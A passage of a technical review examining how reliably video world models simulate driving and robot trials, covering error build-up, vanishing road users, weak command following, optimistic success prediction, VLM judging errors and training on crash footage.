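At ten frames a second, 50 steps last five seconds. The formula gives the worst case, and the last figure shows only that the formula no longer sets a useful limit. If *L* is 1 and the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical total after 50 steps is about 7 cm.

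The value of *L* depends on the situation. When two cars approach a merge, an error of one metre can change which of them goes first, so the error grows quickly. On a straight road, the policy steers back when it detects that its car is off centre, which keeps *L* below 1 for that car's sideways position. This steering does not correct errors in the position of a car in the next lane.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, measured this build-up in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). Their world model generated about 40 frames, or eight seconds, along recorded paths, and they scored each frame's visual difference from the real one with LPIPS, where lower is better. When they replaced every generated frame with the real one before the next step, the score stayed near 0.19. When the model built on its own frames, the score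 rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35. Compressing and decompressing a real frame gives a score of 0.148 by itself. Accumulation caused about three quarters of the error above that level at the end of the run.

### Road users that vanish or appear twice

A video model has no list of objects, so it must infer from earlier frames that a hidden vehicle still exists, and it may no longer have those frames. The single-camera version of OmniDreams has direct access to the last 24 frames and the four-camera version to the last 32, which is 0.8 and 1.1 seconds at 30 frames a second. Both also keep the first frame of the run. If a car spends two seconds behind a truck, the recent frames available to the model no longer show it. Some trace of the car may survive, because the stored values for each frame also reflect the frames before it, but the car is not guaranteed to reappear.

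The model can lose a parked van in the same way when the ego vehicle turns away and back. With several cameras, it can also lose a road user who moves from one camera's view to another's. In OmniDreams, each camera's new frames draw on that camera's past frames and the other cameras' current frames. When a cyclist passes from the front view into the left view, the left camera has no past frames of the cyclist, so its new frames depend on the front view. If the two views disagree, the cyclist may appear in both at incompatible positions, or in neither.

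OmniDreams largely avoids relying on memory because the tester supplies a bounding box for every road user, and the model draws a vehicle where the box is. In *BirdDreams*, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their model without the other vehicles' paths, and vehicles sometimes disappeared at complex intersections. They say motion is hard to learn from camera video alone because vehicles hide one another, their motion is mixed up with texture and lighting, and a shift of ten pixels means a much higher speed for a distant car than for a near one.

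Their own model, BirdDreams, generates a simple overhead map alongside the camera video, and each influences the other. Two cars that overlap in the camera picture are separate on the map. When a car was hidden in the training recordings, the researchers filled in its position on the map from the frames before and after, so the training data included cars that continued to exist while hidden. The map covers a square about 69 metres wide with the ego vehicle in the middle. A car more than about 35 metres ahead therefore appears only in the camera video, and at 50 kilometres an hour the ego vehicle covers that distance in 2.5 seconds.

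Measured rates of disappearance come mainly from short clips. In DrivingGen's internet scenes, the five models listed earlier made a road user vanish abnormally in 2 to 23 percent of 100-frame videos. If the rate is 10 percent and the risk stays constant, a 1,200-frame video has a 72 percent chance of at least one disappearance, and drift would probably raise that chance.

Seo and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare BirdDreams with a version of OmniDreams that also received the road layout but no vehicle paths. The ego vehicle followed paths that differed from the recording. Participants found the surrounding traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57 percent of 375 comparisons and in OmniDreams in 24 percent, with the rest tied. They then marked what was wrong with the video they liked less. One of the problems they could mark, "impossible motion", includes sudden disappearance as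 well as teleporting, sliding and passing through objects.

| Fault marked | OmniDreams version, all comparisons | BirdDreams, all comparisons | OmniDreams version, when it lost | BirdDreams, when it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 27% | 9% | 47% | 38% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% | 42% | 25% |
| No proper reaction to another vehicle | 19% | 11% | 33% | 46% |

The first two columns are minimum rates, because faults were marked only in videos that lost. They also exaggerate the difference between the models, because the OmniDreams version lost more than twice as often and so had more chances to be marked. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, correct for this. They show a smaller advantage for BirdDreams in impossible motion, and missing reactions were more common in its losing videos than in those of the OmniDreams version.

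A road user can also stay in the video but change into a different one. *InstaDrive* (2026) and *ConsisDrive* (2026) run a tracking program on generated video and count identity switches, which occur when the program assigns a new identity to a vehicle it was already following. The tracker also makes mistakes on real video, so the count needs a baseline from real video. Both models receive the positions of road users as input, so this tests consistent drawing more than memory.

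Memory tests outside driving are more direct. *MemoBench* has 360 clips of objects that change while out of sight. A driving equivalent would be a car that keeps moving behind a bus and should emerge further along the road. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a 300-question exam on permanence and solidity and had people rank the videos of 14 models. They also released 1.5 million training samples and trained a model on them that achieved the best result in its category. Their Elo ratings rank the models but do not measure how often objects disappear.

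### Commands that the generated car does not follow

In *ACT-Bench*, Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated driving videos follow the commands given to the model. They paired short nuScenes recordings with 2,286 paths in nine categories, such as curving left, stopping or accelerating. Each world model generated 4.4 seconds of video, and a classifier labelled the manoeuvre shown. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time on real video.

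Vista matched the command in 30.72 percent of cases, and Terra, the researchers' own model, in 44.11 percent. Random guessing among nine categories would match it about 11 percent of the time. In Vista's videos, curves were too straight. The car ended an average of 8.7 metres from the intended final position, compared with 8.2 metres for Terra.

The match rate may understate how well both models follow commands. The classifier has no category for a small shift to the left or right, but 307 of the commands are for such a shift. If those count as mismatches, even a perfect model could only score about 87 percent. A video in which the car slows down instead of stopping as commanded also counts as a complete miss. The comparison favours Terra somewhat, since Terra takes a new instruction at every frame and Vista takes one only once per 22-frame round. In one of Vista's videos, the car drives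 nearly straight during the first round and jerks to the right when the second begins.

More recent models follow a path better, but the errors are still large. Seo and colleagues gave several models the recorded ego path and used the same software to reconstruct the path from the generated and the real video. This is the average distance between the two at matching moments:

| Model | PhysicalAI-AV (200 clips) | nuScenes (150 scenes) |
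|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9.65 m | 6.65 m |
| GEM | 6.59 m | 5.55 m |
| OmniDreams, given only the ego path | 5.88 m | 5.38 m |
| BirdDreams | 3.83 m | 3.42 m |

BirdDreams uses its overhead map for steering. If the command is to drive two metres forward, the program shifts the latest map by two metres and gives it to the model as a hint of how the scene would move if every other vehicle stood still. The model predicts the rest. The average error is still 3.8 metres, which is about the width of a lane if sideways, or about a quarter of a second of driving at 50 kilometres an hour if along the road. Reconstruction errors probably account for some of this error.

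The generated car can also respond too weakly to small steering commands. Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth sideways shift of half a metre over 25 frames. On average over 1,500 rollouts, the car moved in the right direction but not far enough.

### Other drivers who react wrongly

In one ACT-Bench video, the ego vehicle receives a command to stop while following another car, and the car ahead stops too. Arai and colleagues call this causal misalignment, because the car ahead has no reason to stop. A likely cause is that in recorded traffic the ego vehicle usually stops because the car in front has stopped, so the two stops occur together in the training data. Arai and colleagues give examples of the fault but do not report how often it occurs.

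Simulated cars can also fail to stop for the car ahead. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) studies learned traffic models, which move vehicles on a map and produce no video. In one scene, the ego vehicle stops as the light turns yellow, and the car behind drives into it. When the traffic model controls every vehicle, both cars continue through the intersection, so the collision appears only when something outside the model, such as a policy under test, drives the ego vehicle.

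The researchers counted such cases using a realism score, which is higher when simulated traffic is more like recorded traffic. They ran each of 4,393 scenarios twice, once with the model driving the ego vehicle and once with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path. If the score fell by more than 0.05 in the second run, with or without the ego vehicle in the calculation, they counted the traffic model as confused.

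| Traffic model | Realism score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but twice the confusion rate, so the usual score is a poor guide to how a model behaves around an outside policy. SMART was trained on recorded histories, so its training included vehicles it did not control. Control dropout gives TrafficBots similar training by making a random tenth of the vehicles follow their recorded paths. This more than halved its confusion rate and barely changed its realism. Also scoring the vehicles that directly affect the ego vehicle raised the original TrafficBots confusion rate to 24.8 percent. Confusion covers any large loss of realism, so these are not collision rates.

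These errors have serious consequences for reinforcement learning. Suppose driving through a yellow light causes a collision in 2 percent of simulated runs, while stopping causes a collision in 10 percent because the car behind doesn't brake. A policy trained to minimise collisions would learn to drive through. Schofield and colleagues warn that such errors may also make a policy too cautious or lead it to avoid situations that involve other drivers.

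Video simulators can have the same fault. OmniDreams takes the other vehicles' paths as input, and when those paths come from recordings, the vehicles cannot react to the policy. In NVIDIA's 20-second policy tests, rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of one policy's 6.9% collision rate and 3.0 points of another's 4.2%. The other vehicles may have caused some of these collisions, but the published figures do not separate them by cause.

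A model that generates the other drivers has a different limitation. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that such a model receives only the history before the policy's new action, so it generates a plausible future that may differ from what would have happened that day. If a child ran into the road two seconds later in the recording, the child may never appear in the rollout. To measure the difference, the paper runs the same scene twice in the CARLA simulator with different ego actions, which gives an exact counterfactual to compare with the model's prediction.

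### Which errors favour the policy

Most of these faults can change a test result in either direction, depending on what the policy was doing at the time.

| Fault | The policy looks safer if | The policy looks more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| A road user vanishes | they were about to collide | the road user returns too close to avoid |
| A road user appears twice | the extra one makes the policy slow down before a real hazard | the policy hits the extra one or brakes hard for it |
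| Steering or braking comes out too weak | the command was a mistake | the command was an attempt to avoid a crash |
| The car ahead copies the ego vehicle | the policy fails to brake and the car ahead also drives on | the policy slows down and the car ahead stops in its way |
| The car behind does not react | the policy drives through lights where it should stop | the policy stops correctly |
| The picture drifts | a hazard fades into ordinary road | the lane markings fade and the policy leaves its lane |

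Faults in the middle column lower collision recall, and those in the right-hand column raise the false collision rate. When a road user vanishes, the policy usually looks safer than it is, because it can't collide with something that is no longer there. A car behind that doesn't react to the ego vehicle usually makes the policy look less safe, unless the test counts only collisions that the ego vehicle caused.

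### Training a model on its own output

In ordinary training, a model predicts the next frame from perfect recorded frames, so it never practises working from its own imperfect ones. The systems here deal with this mismatch in three ways:

- **Added noise.** For 30 percent of its training samples, comma.ai adds noise to the past frames but labels them as clean, so the model learns not to trust its history completely. Goff and colleagues call this essential, although they give no figures for a version without it.
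- **Resampled history.** BirdDreams adds noise to a recorded drive and has the model clean it up piece by piece, each piece based on the last. The result contains the model's own mistakes, and the model then learns to predict the true continuation from it.
- **Self Forcing.** OmniDreams generates a whole video from its own frames during training. Other networks estimate how the generated videos differ from real ones as a group, and training reduces that difference. No generated video has to match a particular recording.

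The OmniDreams team compared Self Forcing with the training stage before it, which used recorded frames with varying amounts of noise. FVD fell from 31.7 to 24.8 with Self Forcing. A vehicle detector's score on the generated video, which reflects whether vehicles appear where the boxes put them, rose from 0.221 to 0.400. Part of the gain came from 58,000 selected high-quality videos that the team used only in the Self Forcing stage.

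With Self Forcing alone, the scene still drifted and degraded once a run became longer than the training videos. The team therefore continued training with a teacher, a slower model that processes much longer videos at once. The next table gives the FVD for each part of a 20-second run.

| Teacher | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
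| Long videos | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The longer teacher reduced the final score by about a third, but the last five seconds are still 2.8 times as far from real video as the first five. In its summary, NVIDIA describes runs of several minutes as stable "without obvious visual collapse". That is a much weaker standard than a stable FVD, and neither standard tests whether every pedestrian remains in the scene.

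Other developers change the model's design. Zeng and Dong describe Epona, which separates predicting change over time from drawing detail, and LongDWM, which uses fine-grained motion to supervise predictions over longer steps. According to them, Orbis stays stable for longer when it predicts continuous values than when it chooses from a fixed set of visual tokens. *HorizonDrive* (2026) ran its model in a closed loop with a planner and a fixed memory budget, and the lanes and traffic stay coherent in its example images. The model received a map and boxes for the other vehicles at every step, which makes coherence easier to maintain.

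### The cost of running in real time

The single-camera version of OmniDreams produces 68 frames a second on one GPU, and the four-camera version produces 105 frames a second per camera on 16 GPUs. The neutral world model in the accident tests produced about one frame a second. Much of OmniDreams' speed comes from using only two denoising steps and a short memory.

The model's FVD of 24.8 comes from a version with the original, slower decoder. In the fastest configuration, which uses a faster decoder, FVD worsens to 45.4 and the vehicle detection score falls from 0.400 to 0.376, although NVIDIA says that making the model real-time did not reduce its quality.

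The four-camera version also generates 16 frames at a time, and every vehicle's path through those frames has to be fixed in advance. A policy can therefore respond to new images only every 533 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7.4 metres. This could make a policy that normally reacts faster look more dangerous than it is.

To check the results, the team ran four policies in 501 scenes, first in OmniDreams and then in NuRec, which reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D. The policies ranked in the same order by total incidents in both simulators. This is encouraging, but three of the four were the same policy with different numbers of cameras, and a random order would match 1 time in 24. The test also counted only incidents that happened while the ego vehicle was within four metres of its recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls the result direct evidence that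 the simulator is a faithful proxy for the real world. That claim is too strong because both simulators received the same traffic and could share its faults.

### A policy trained in a world model and used on roads

The comma.ai study shows that a world model with measurable drift and weak steering can still train a useful policy. Goff and colleagues trained one policy on recordings alone, one in a simulator that shifts real camera images to a new viewpoint, and one in their world model. They tested all three in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator.

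| Training | Returned to lane centre | Completed lane change | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy trained only on recordings predicted human driving best but drove worst when its own mistakes affected what it faced next. Training in either simulator corrected this. The team then released the other two policies to 500 openpilot users for about two months. The policy trained in the world model steered for 52 percent of the distance over 40,026 trips, and the one trained with shifted images steered for 48 percent over 47,047 trips. According to a companion post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the work shipped in openpilot 0.10.

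Several features of the training reduced the harm from the world model's faults. The model received one second of the real recording from later in the drive, so each rollout had a known end point to move towards. The same information supplied the policy's target actions, which showed it how to return to where the human driver had been. The team also limited the visual information reaching the steering part of the policy to about 700 bits, so that it could not learn to exploit flaws in the simulated images.

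The same arrangement would be unreliable for testing, because recorded endings are almost always safe and supplying one would pull the rollout away from a crash that the policy was about to cause. On the road, the learned policy controlled only the steering. A conventional system with radar controlled the speed, so the policy never had to brake for a pedestrian, and a supervising driver could take over at any time. The study reports how much people used the system but gives no crash or intervention rates.

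## Robot trials compared with the same trials inside a world model

A robot can usually repeat a tabletop task hundreds of times at little risk, so comparing real trials with the same trials in a world model is much more practical for robots than for car crashes. Some studies that made this comparison found that a world model ranks policies in almost the same order as real trials do. Studies that looked at single tasks, or at how policies fail, found much weaker agreement.

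### Success rates, correlation and rank

Each policy has a success rate in the reference environment, *x*, and another in the world model, *y*. Most studies summarise the agreement across policies with the Pearson correlation:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, however steep or high that line is. Take four invented policies:

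| Policy | Success in the reference environment | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 65% |
| D | 40% | 70% |

These figures would result if the model turned half of all failures into successes and never turned a success into a failure. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but every success rate is 30 to 45 points too high, with the largest error for the worst policy. A developer who requires a success rate of 50 percent would accept all four policies, although none reaches that rate in the robot trials.

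Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* also uses the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the evaluator looks for others that the model places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among them. The MMRV is the average of these gaps:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| · *wrong*(*i*, *j*)

Here *wrong* is 1 if the model reverses the order of the two policies and 0 otherwise. In the example, the MMRV is zero. It would be 0.05 if the model swapped the scores of A and B, and 0.25 if the model swapped those of A and D. Like the correlation, the MMRV does not detect inflation that affects every policy, but the average difference between the two success rates would.

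### Google DeepMind's trials with a two-armed robot

DeepMind's team checked its simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator was a version of Veo 2, a general video generator, that the team had adapted to produce the views from the robot's four cameras. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The trials covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions containing typos and others written in another language.

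The world model ranked the eight policies accurately. Success rates in the world model rose roughly in line with the real ones but were lower.

The team then tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image-editing program to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt these scenes by hand for the real robot. For the policy that had done best on the ordinary tasks, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least, the cloth more and the new object most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. A correlation over so few conditions is very uncertain, but the low MMRV means that any conditions the model ranked in the wrong order had similar real success rates.

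Five policies also ran in the edited scenes. The world model worked well for comparing them when the background or the toys changed, but comparing them on new objects was harder because every policy did badly. The videos helped explain these failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy went for a familiar banana instead.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes with a hazard that the policy could recognise only by combining the picture with the instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy touched a person's hand with the gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the researchers restaged these scenes with props.

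This is good evidence that a world model can reveal dangerous decisions before anyone is at risk. In both examples, the danger came from where the policy moved the robot, so the model did not have to predict whether the screen would crack. The team does not report how many unsafe behaviours occur on the real robot but not in the model, so the method's recall is unknown.

### RoboWorld and a real-world leaderboard

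Jeon, Ye and colleagues reported an even closer match in *RoboWorld* (July 2026). They trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and started its rollouts from the first images of trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their performance on real robots. They ran eight policies in the model, generating 4,186 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Even with only eight policies, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.00. The whole evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours.

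This result is based on scores from a VLM judge, which gives each rollout between 0 and 5 points for progress on the task. The policy keeps some credit if the world model breaks down along the way. For example, a rollout earns 3 points if the object falls apart as the robot touches it. When Jeon and colleagues used plain success rates instead, the correlation fell to 0.901.

Partial credit probably helps the ranking because better policies reach the right object more often. But a policy that would have dropped the object gets the same 3 points as one that would have held it. The score therefore contains little information about failures after contact, where this world model is weakest. The generated scene is usually stable until the robot touches something, but then the object may disintegrate, take on an unrealistic shape or change appearance between frames.

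The researchers also tested the policies in generated scenes such as a mine tunnel and an underwater station, and the results again correlated highly (0.970) with the same leaderboard. Nobody ran the robots in such places, so this shows only that the ranking changed little with the scenery. If different policies worked best in real mines, the high correlation would be a sign that the world model's ranking was wrong.

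### Why contact is hard to predict

Small differences in force can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Two fingers that each press on a mug with force *F* can hold it by friction if

2*μF* ≥ *mg*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *m* the mug's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram mug and a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger must press with at least 3.7 newtons. At 3.5 newtons the mug slips, and at 4 newtons it stays in the gripper. Because the mug is rigid, the fingers are in almost the same place in both cases, and the pictures before the lift look the same. A camera measures neither the force nor the friction.

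When grasps that look identical can end differently, the model should predict a mixture of outcomes. If 30 out of 100 such grasps end in a drop, about 30 percent of the model's rollouts should too. A model that always generates the more common outcome would turn a success rate of 70 percent into 100 percent, and a success rate of 30 percent into zero.

In one simulated scene from *WorldFailBench*, moving a cup from 20 to 24 centimetres away from its original position reduces a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. If the generated cup drifts by that distance, the test result changes from success to failure.

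Once the robot has disturbed an object, each new frame also builds on a less reliable picture of it. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds in rollouts from CtrlWorld. To reduce this, they trained the model further on its own output. The model first generated up to nine short clips in a row and then 16 alternative continuations. They compared these continuations with the recorded video and trained the model to favour the closest ones.

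On DROID recordings, this lowered LPIPS, the measure of visual difference, by 14 percent for the fixed cameras, and people preferred the new videos in 80 percent of comparisons. In a separate test by Jeon and colleagues on 20-second RoboArena recordings, LPIPS was only 5 percent lower than CtrlWorld's, and FVD was slightly worse. All of these figures measure visual quality, so they can miss physical errors, such as a bowl that keeps its shape but stays in a gripper that should have dropped it.

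### Failures that become successes

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define optimism bias as the share of commands that should fail for which the model generates a success. They keep the starting picture the same and alter a working sequence of commands to cause one of six common errors: too little grip force, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or a gripper that overshoots the object. Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a description of the error.

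Their explanation resembles the survivorship bias in driving data: because most robot demonstrations succeed, a model can learn to predict success from the first picture and give little weight to the action. They write this as a product:

*p*(*video* | *picture*, *action*) ∝ *p*_prior(*video* | *picture*) × *p*_residual(*video* | *picture*, *action*)

If the first term strongly favours success, a weak second term cannot outweigh it, even when the gripper is commanded to open too early.

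Across 12 model configurations, Yang and colleagues found that optimism bias was widespread and that larger models did not reliably follow actions better. The exact rates are unclear because the paper's table and text disagree. In a pilot study with human annotators, the bias of the video generator Happy Horse is 35.7 percent in the table and 62.1 percent in the text. The table may list the share of failures that each model preserved, since it marks higher values as better and the text describes a model listed at only 15 percent as substantially biased. If so, the four models tested turned 50 to 85 percent of failures into successes, rather than the 15 to 50 percent that the table's label implies. Yang and colleagues also infer the correct outcome from basic physics, so a real robot might have succeeded in some mild cases.

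The WMBench benchmark in *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs generated rollouts with real robot rollouts in eight families of tasks. People scored the generated rollouts from 0 to 3, giving at least 2 to any whose outcome matched the real trial. In the paper, each of the 324,000 rollouts is a short segment. An episode contains 20 to 30 segments, so there were about 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes.

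Ma and colleagues compared success rates on real robots with those inside world models for four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring out fries. World models from a public competition often overestimated success. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates. Its headline improvement of 14.9 percent, however, is an average over six video measures, including aesthetic quality, and does not measure how closely its success rates match the real ones. The team still considers the tendency to underestimate contact failures a problem to solve.

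Adding failed attempts to the training data is an obvious way to make a world model's predictions less optimistic, but how the model receives commands also matters. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on one base model, scoring how accurately the generated arm followed its recorded path. Without any action input, the score was 0.158. Cross-attention, which lets the video network look up the commands as a separate input, raised it only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movement as a map aligned with the picture raised it to 0.353. This fits the idea that a weak action signal can allow overly optimistic predictions.

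DeepMind's model had the opposite bias. False successes and false failures can cancel out, as missed and false collisions can in driving, so a model may predict the average success rate accurately and still get many individual trials wrong.

### Whether policies fail in the same way

*WorldFailBench* (October 2026) compares the failures themselves. It uses 5,000 reference trials in RoboTwin (a simulator of two-armed robots), 1,500 in LIBERO and 400 on a real G1 humanoid that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. It pairs these with rollouts from seven world models in RoboTwin and six in the other two settings. Before the tests, each world model received another 60,000 steps of training on expert demonstrations from the same setting.

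The comparison covers three aspects of failure:

- **Type:** a planning failure, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one.
- **Stage:** the step at which the task goes wrong, for example grasping or placing.
- **Boundary:** a small change in an object's position, angle or size that sharply changes the policy's success rate.

Two runs of the same policy can differ by chance, so the researchers also repeated the simulated reference trials and compared the two sets of results. In the table, "repeat" is the agreement between the two sets.

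| Measure | RoboTwin, repeat | RoboTwin, seven models | LIBERO, repeat | LIBERO, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 4.5 points | 27.1 to 38.1 points |
| Correlation across policies, failure type | 0.81 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.19 to 0.24 |
| Correlation across policies, failure stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.68 | −0.27 to 0.23 |
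| Correct direction of change at a boundary | 95–100% | 26–76% | 85–95% | 0–18% |

In a RoboTwin task that involves arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of the reference trials and failed at placement in 16 percent. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6 and 46 percent. A developer relying on DreamDojo's results could try to improve how the robot puts blocks down, when its main problem is picking them up.

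To find boundaries, the researchers looked for neighbouring conditions in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They chose 60 such pairs in each simulator, then measured the reference success rates again with new trials so that chance differences in the search would not affect the result. In RoboTwin, the world models understated the size of the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2 percent). These comparisons are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs.

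In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

When a world model understates a change, a policy looks more robust than it is, but not necessarily successful. In a LIBERO task, turning a book by another 10 degrees lowered the real success rate from 100 to 70 percent, while three world models predicted zero at both angles. A tester using these models would think the policy useless and miss the angle at which it becomes less reliable.

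On the real G1, errors in failure-type frequency averaged 9 to 24 points, depending on the model. These errors look smaller than those in the simulated results, but the study has no repeated G1 trials, so it is unclear how much of the error is due to chance. Accuracy also varied between tasks. With the world model A2World, the correlation for failure stage was 0.47 for sweeping and 0.05 for collecting clothes, although each figure is based on only four versions of a policy.

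*WorldFailBench* also found weak agreement on plain success rates. In RoboTwin, the best world model correlated at 0.60 with the reference environment, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Repeated trials in the reference environment reached 0.94, so chance explains little of the gap. All seven world models fell far below RoboWorld's 0.989.

The difference is probably due partly to how the correlations are calculated. *WorldFailBench* calculates the correlation within each task and then averages over tasks, while RoboWorld compares overall scores. A world model that overrates a policy on one task and underrates it on another can still get the overall score about right. The *WorldFailBench* policies also received only one camera view, and three of the five RoboTwin policies were the same system trained on different amounts of data. A high correlation on a leaderboard is therefore good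 evidence that a world model can compare general-purpose policies overall, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between two versions of a policy for one task.

### Errors of the world model and errors of the judge

A reported success rate can also be wrong because the judge misread the video. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 percent of trials on the real robot and 60 percent in the world model. If the judge also counts a tenth of the generated failures as successes, the reported rate is 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64 percent. The world model has added 10 points and the judge 4. If the world model instead showed success in 46 percent of trials, the same judge would report about 51 percent, and the system would look almost perfectly calibrated because the two errors nearly cancel.

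In a check of about 100 RoboWorld rollouts, the VLM judge's scores were about one point higher than human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. The judge sometimes gave full marks when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Jeon and colleagues told it to decide success from the two fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to spot faults in the generated video. When the judge used all three views to decide success, the rank correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862.

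Extra training can improve a VLM judge. In WMBench, an untrained VLM's ratings of physical contact correlated slightly negatively (−0.11) with human scores for whole rollouts. Ma and colleagues then trained a VLM on human annotations, and they report that its scores matched human scores for 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos and were within one level for 99.2 percent. A one-level difference can still mean judging a wrong outcome to be correct, because the boundary between the two falls between scores of 1 and 2.

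Judging errors are unlikely to explain the main results of *WorldFailBench*. Two VLMs labelled each video as a success or a failure, and a human expert decided the cases where they disagreed. On a sample of reference videos, these labels matched the simulator's record of success 99.8 percent of the time. Generated videos have no such record, so people reviewed a random sample of those on which the two VLMs agreed, and confirmed 97 percent of the labels. The researchers also let 3,500 failed rollouts run for longer in case they had stopped them too early, and only 17 went on to succeed.

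## Experiments that add crashes and failures to the training data

When a world model predicts safe driving or robot success too often, an obvious remedy is to add crashes and failures to its training data. Developers take these examples from dashcam footage, conventional simulators, altered versions of recorded drives and robots' own mistakes. Each source introduces its own errors, and the added examples may also change how often the model predicts a crash.

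### Crash footage and supplied boxes

*Ctrl-Crash* uses about 7,500 clips from the MM-AU accident collection. It first trains a general video generator on these clips, then adds a network that follows two further inputs: boxes around the road users, and a label for the type of crash, such as the ego vehicle hitting another vehicle. During this second stage, it often removes the boxes from a random frame onwards, so the model also learns to continue a movement after seeing only its start.

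Boxes for the whole clip determine much of the motion. A comparison with Ctrl-V, an earlier model of similar design trained without crash footage, helps show how much the boxes contribute. Each clip has 25 frames, and both measures compare the generated video with the real crash.

| Model | Frames with boxes | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-V | 25 | 0.367 | 16.8 |
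| Ctrl-Crash | 0 | 0.386 | 16.6 |
| Ctrl-Crash | 3 | 0.359 | 17.3 |
| Ctrl-Crash | 9 | 0.339 | 17.8 |
| Ctrl-Crash | 25 | 0.311 | 18.3 |

Ctrl-Crash came slightly closer to the real footage with three frames of bounding boxes, or half a second of movement, than Ctrl-V did with all 25 frames. Ctrl-V also failed to generate a crash from boxes alone. Given the boxes from a rear-end collision, it kept the car ahead at a distance, and given those from a head-on collision, it generated a video in which one car vanished at the moment of impact. The boxes therefore don't explain all of Ctrl-Crash's improvement. The crash label may explain part of it, because Ctrl-V has no such input.

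A policy test cannot supply the label or the boxes for the moments after an impact. *Ctrl-Crash* reports visual similarity and viewers' preferences, but not collision recall or a false collision rate. It tests only on held-out accident clips, so it is unknown whether performance on ordinary driving got worse. The neutral world model provides better evidence that crash footage raises recall. It used the same accident collection but received no paths for other road users.

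Ctrl-Crash's training data excludes accidents that involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorbikes, because its developers wanted to avoid teaching the model to generate violent scenes. They also note that 2D bounding boxes capture rotation poorly, which makes spinning cars look less realistic.

### Dangerous driving from a simulator

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator to collect dangerous driving with an exact record of the car's path. A competent driving program controlled the car for one second. For the next four seconds, another program steered it off course, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated towards the vehicle ahead.

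About half of the 88,000 CARLA clips are hazardous. The team combined all of them with 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and four million from OpenDV, so hazardous simulated clips make up only about 1 percent of the collection. They also changed the training to put more weight on movement. They added a loss term that compares how the generated and recorded scenes change over several time intervals, and they trained the model more often on heavily noised video, where it cannot reconstruct a frame by averaging the neighbouring ones.

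Adding the simulated CARLA clips to the training data also helped the model follow a given path on ordinary drives. On drives from the Waymo dataset, which neither version had trained on, the path-following error was 1.18 for a version trained without the clips and 0.86 for the version trained with them. The measuring method gives an error of 0.58 even on real video, so the clips removed about half of the error above that level.

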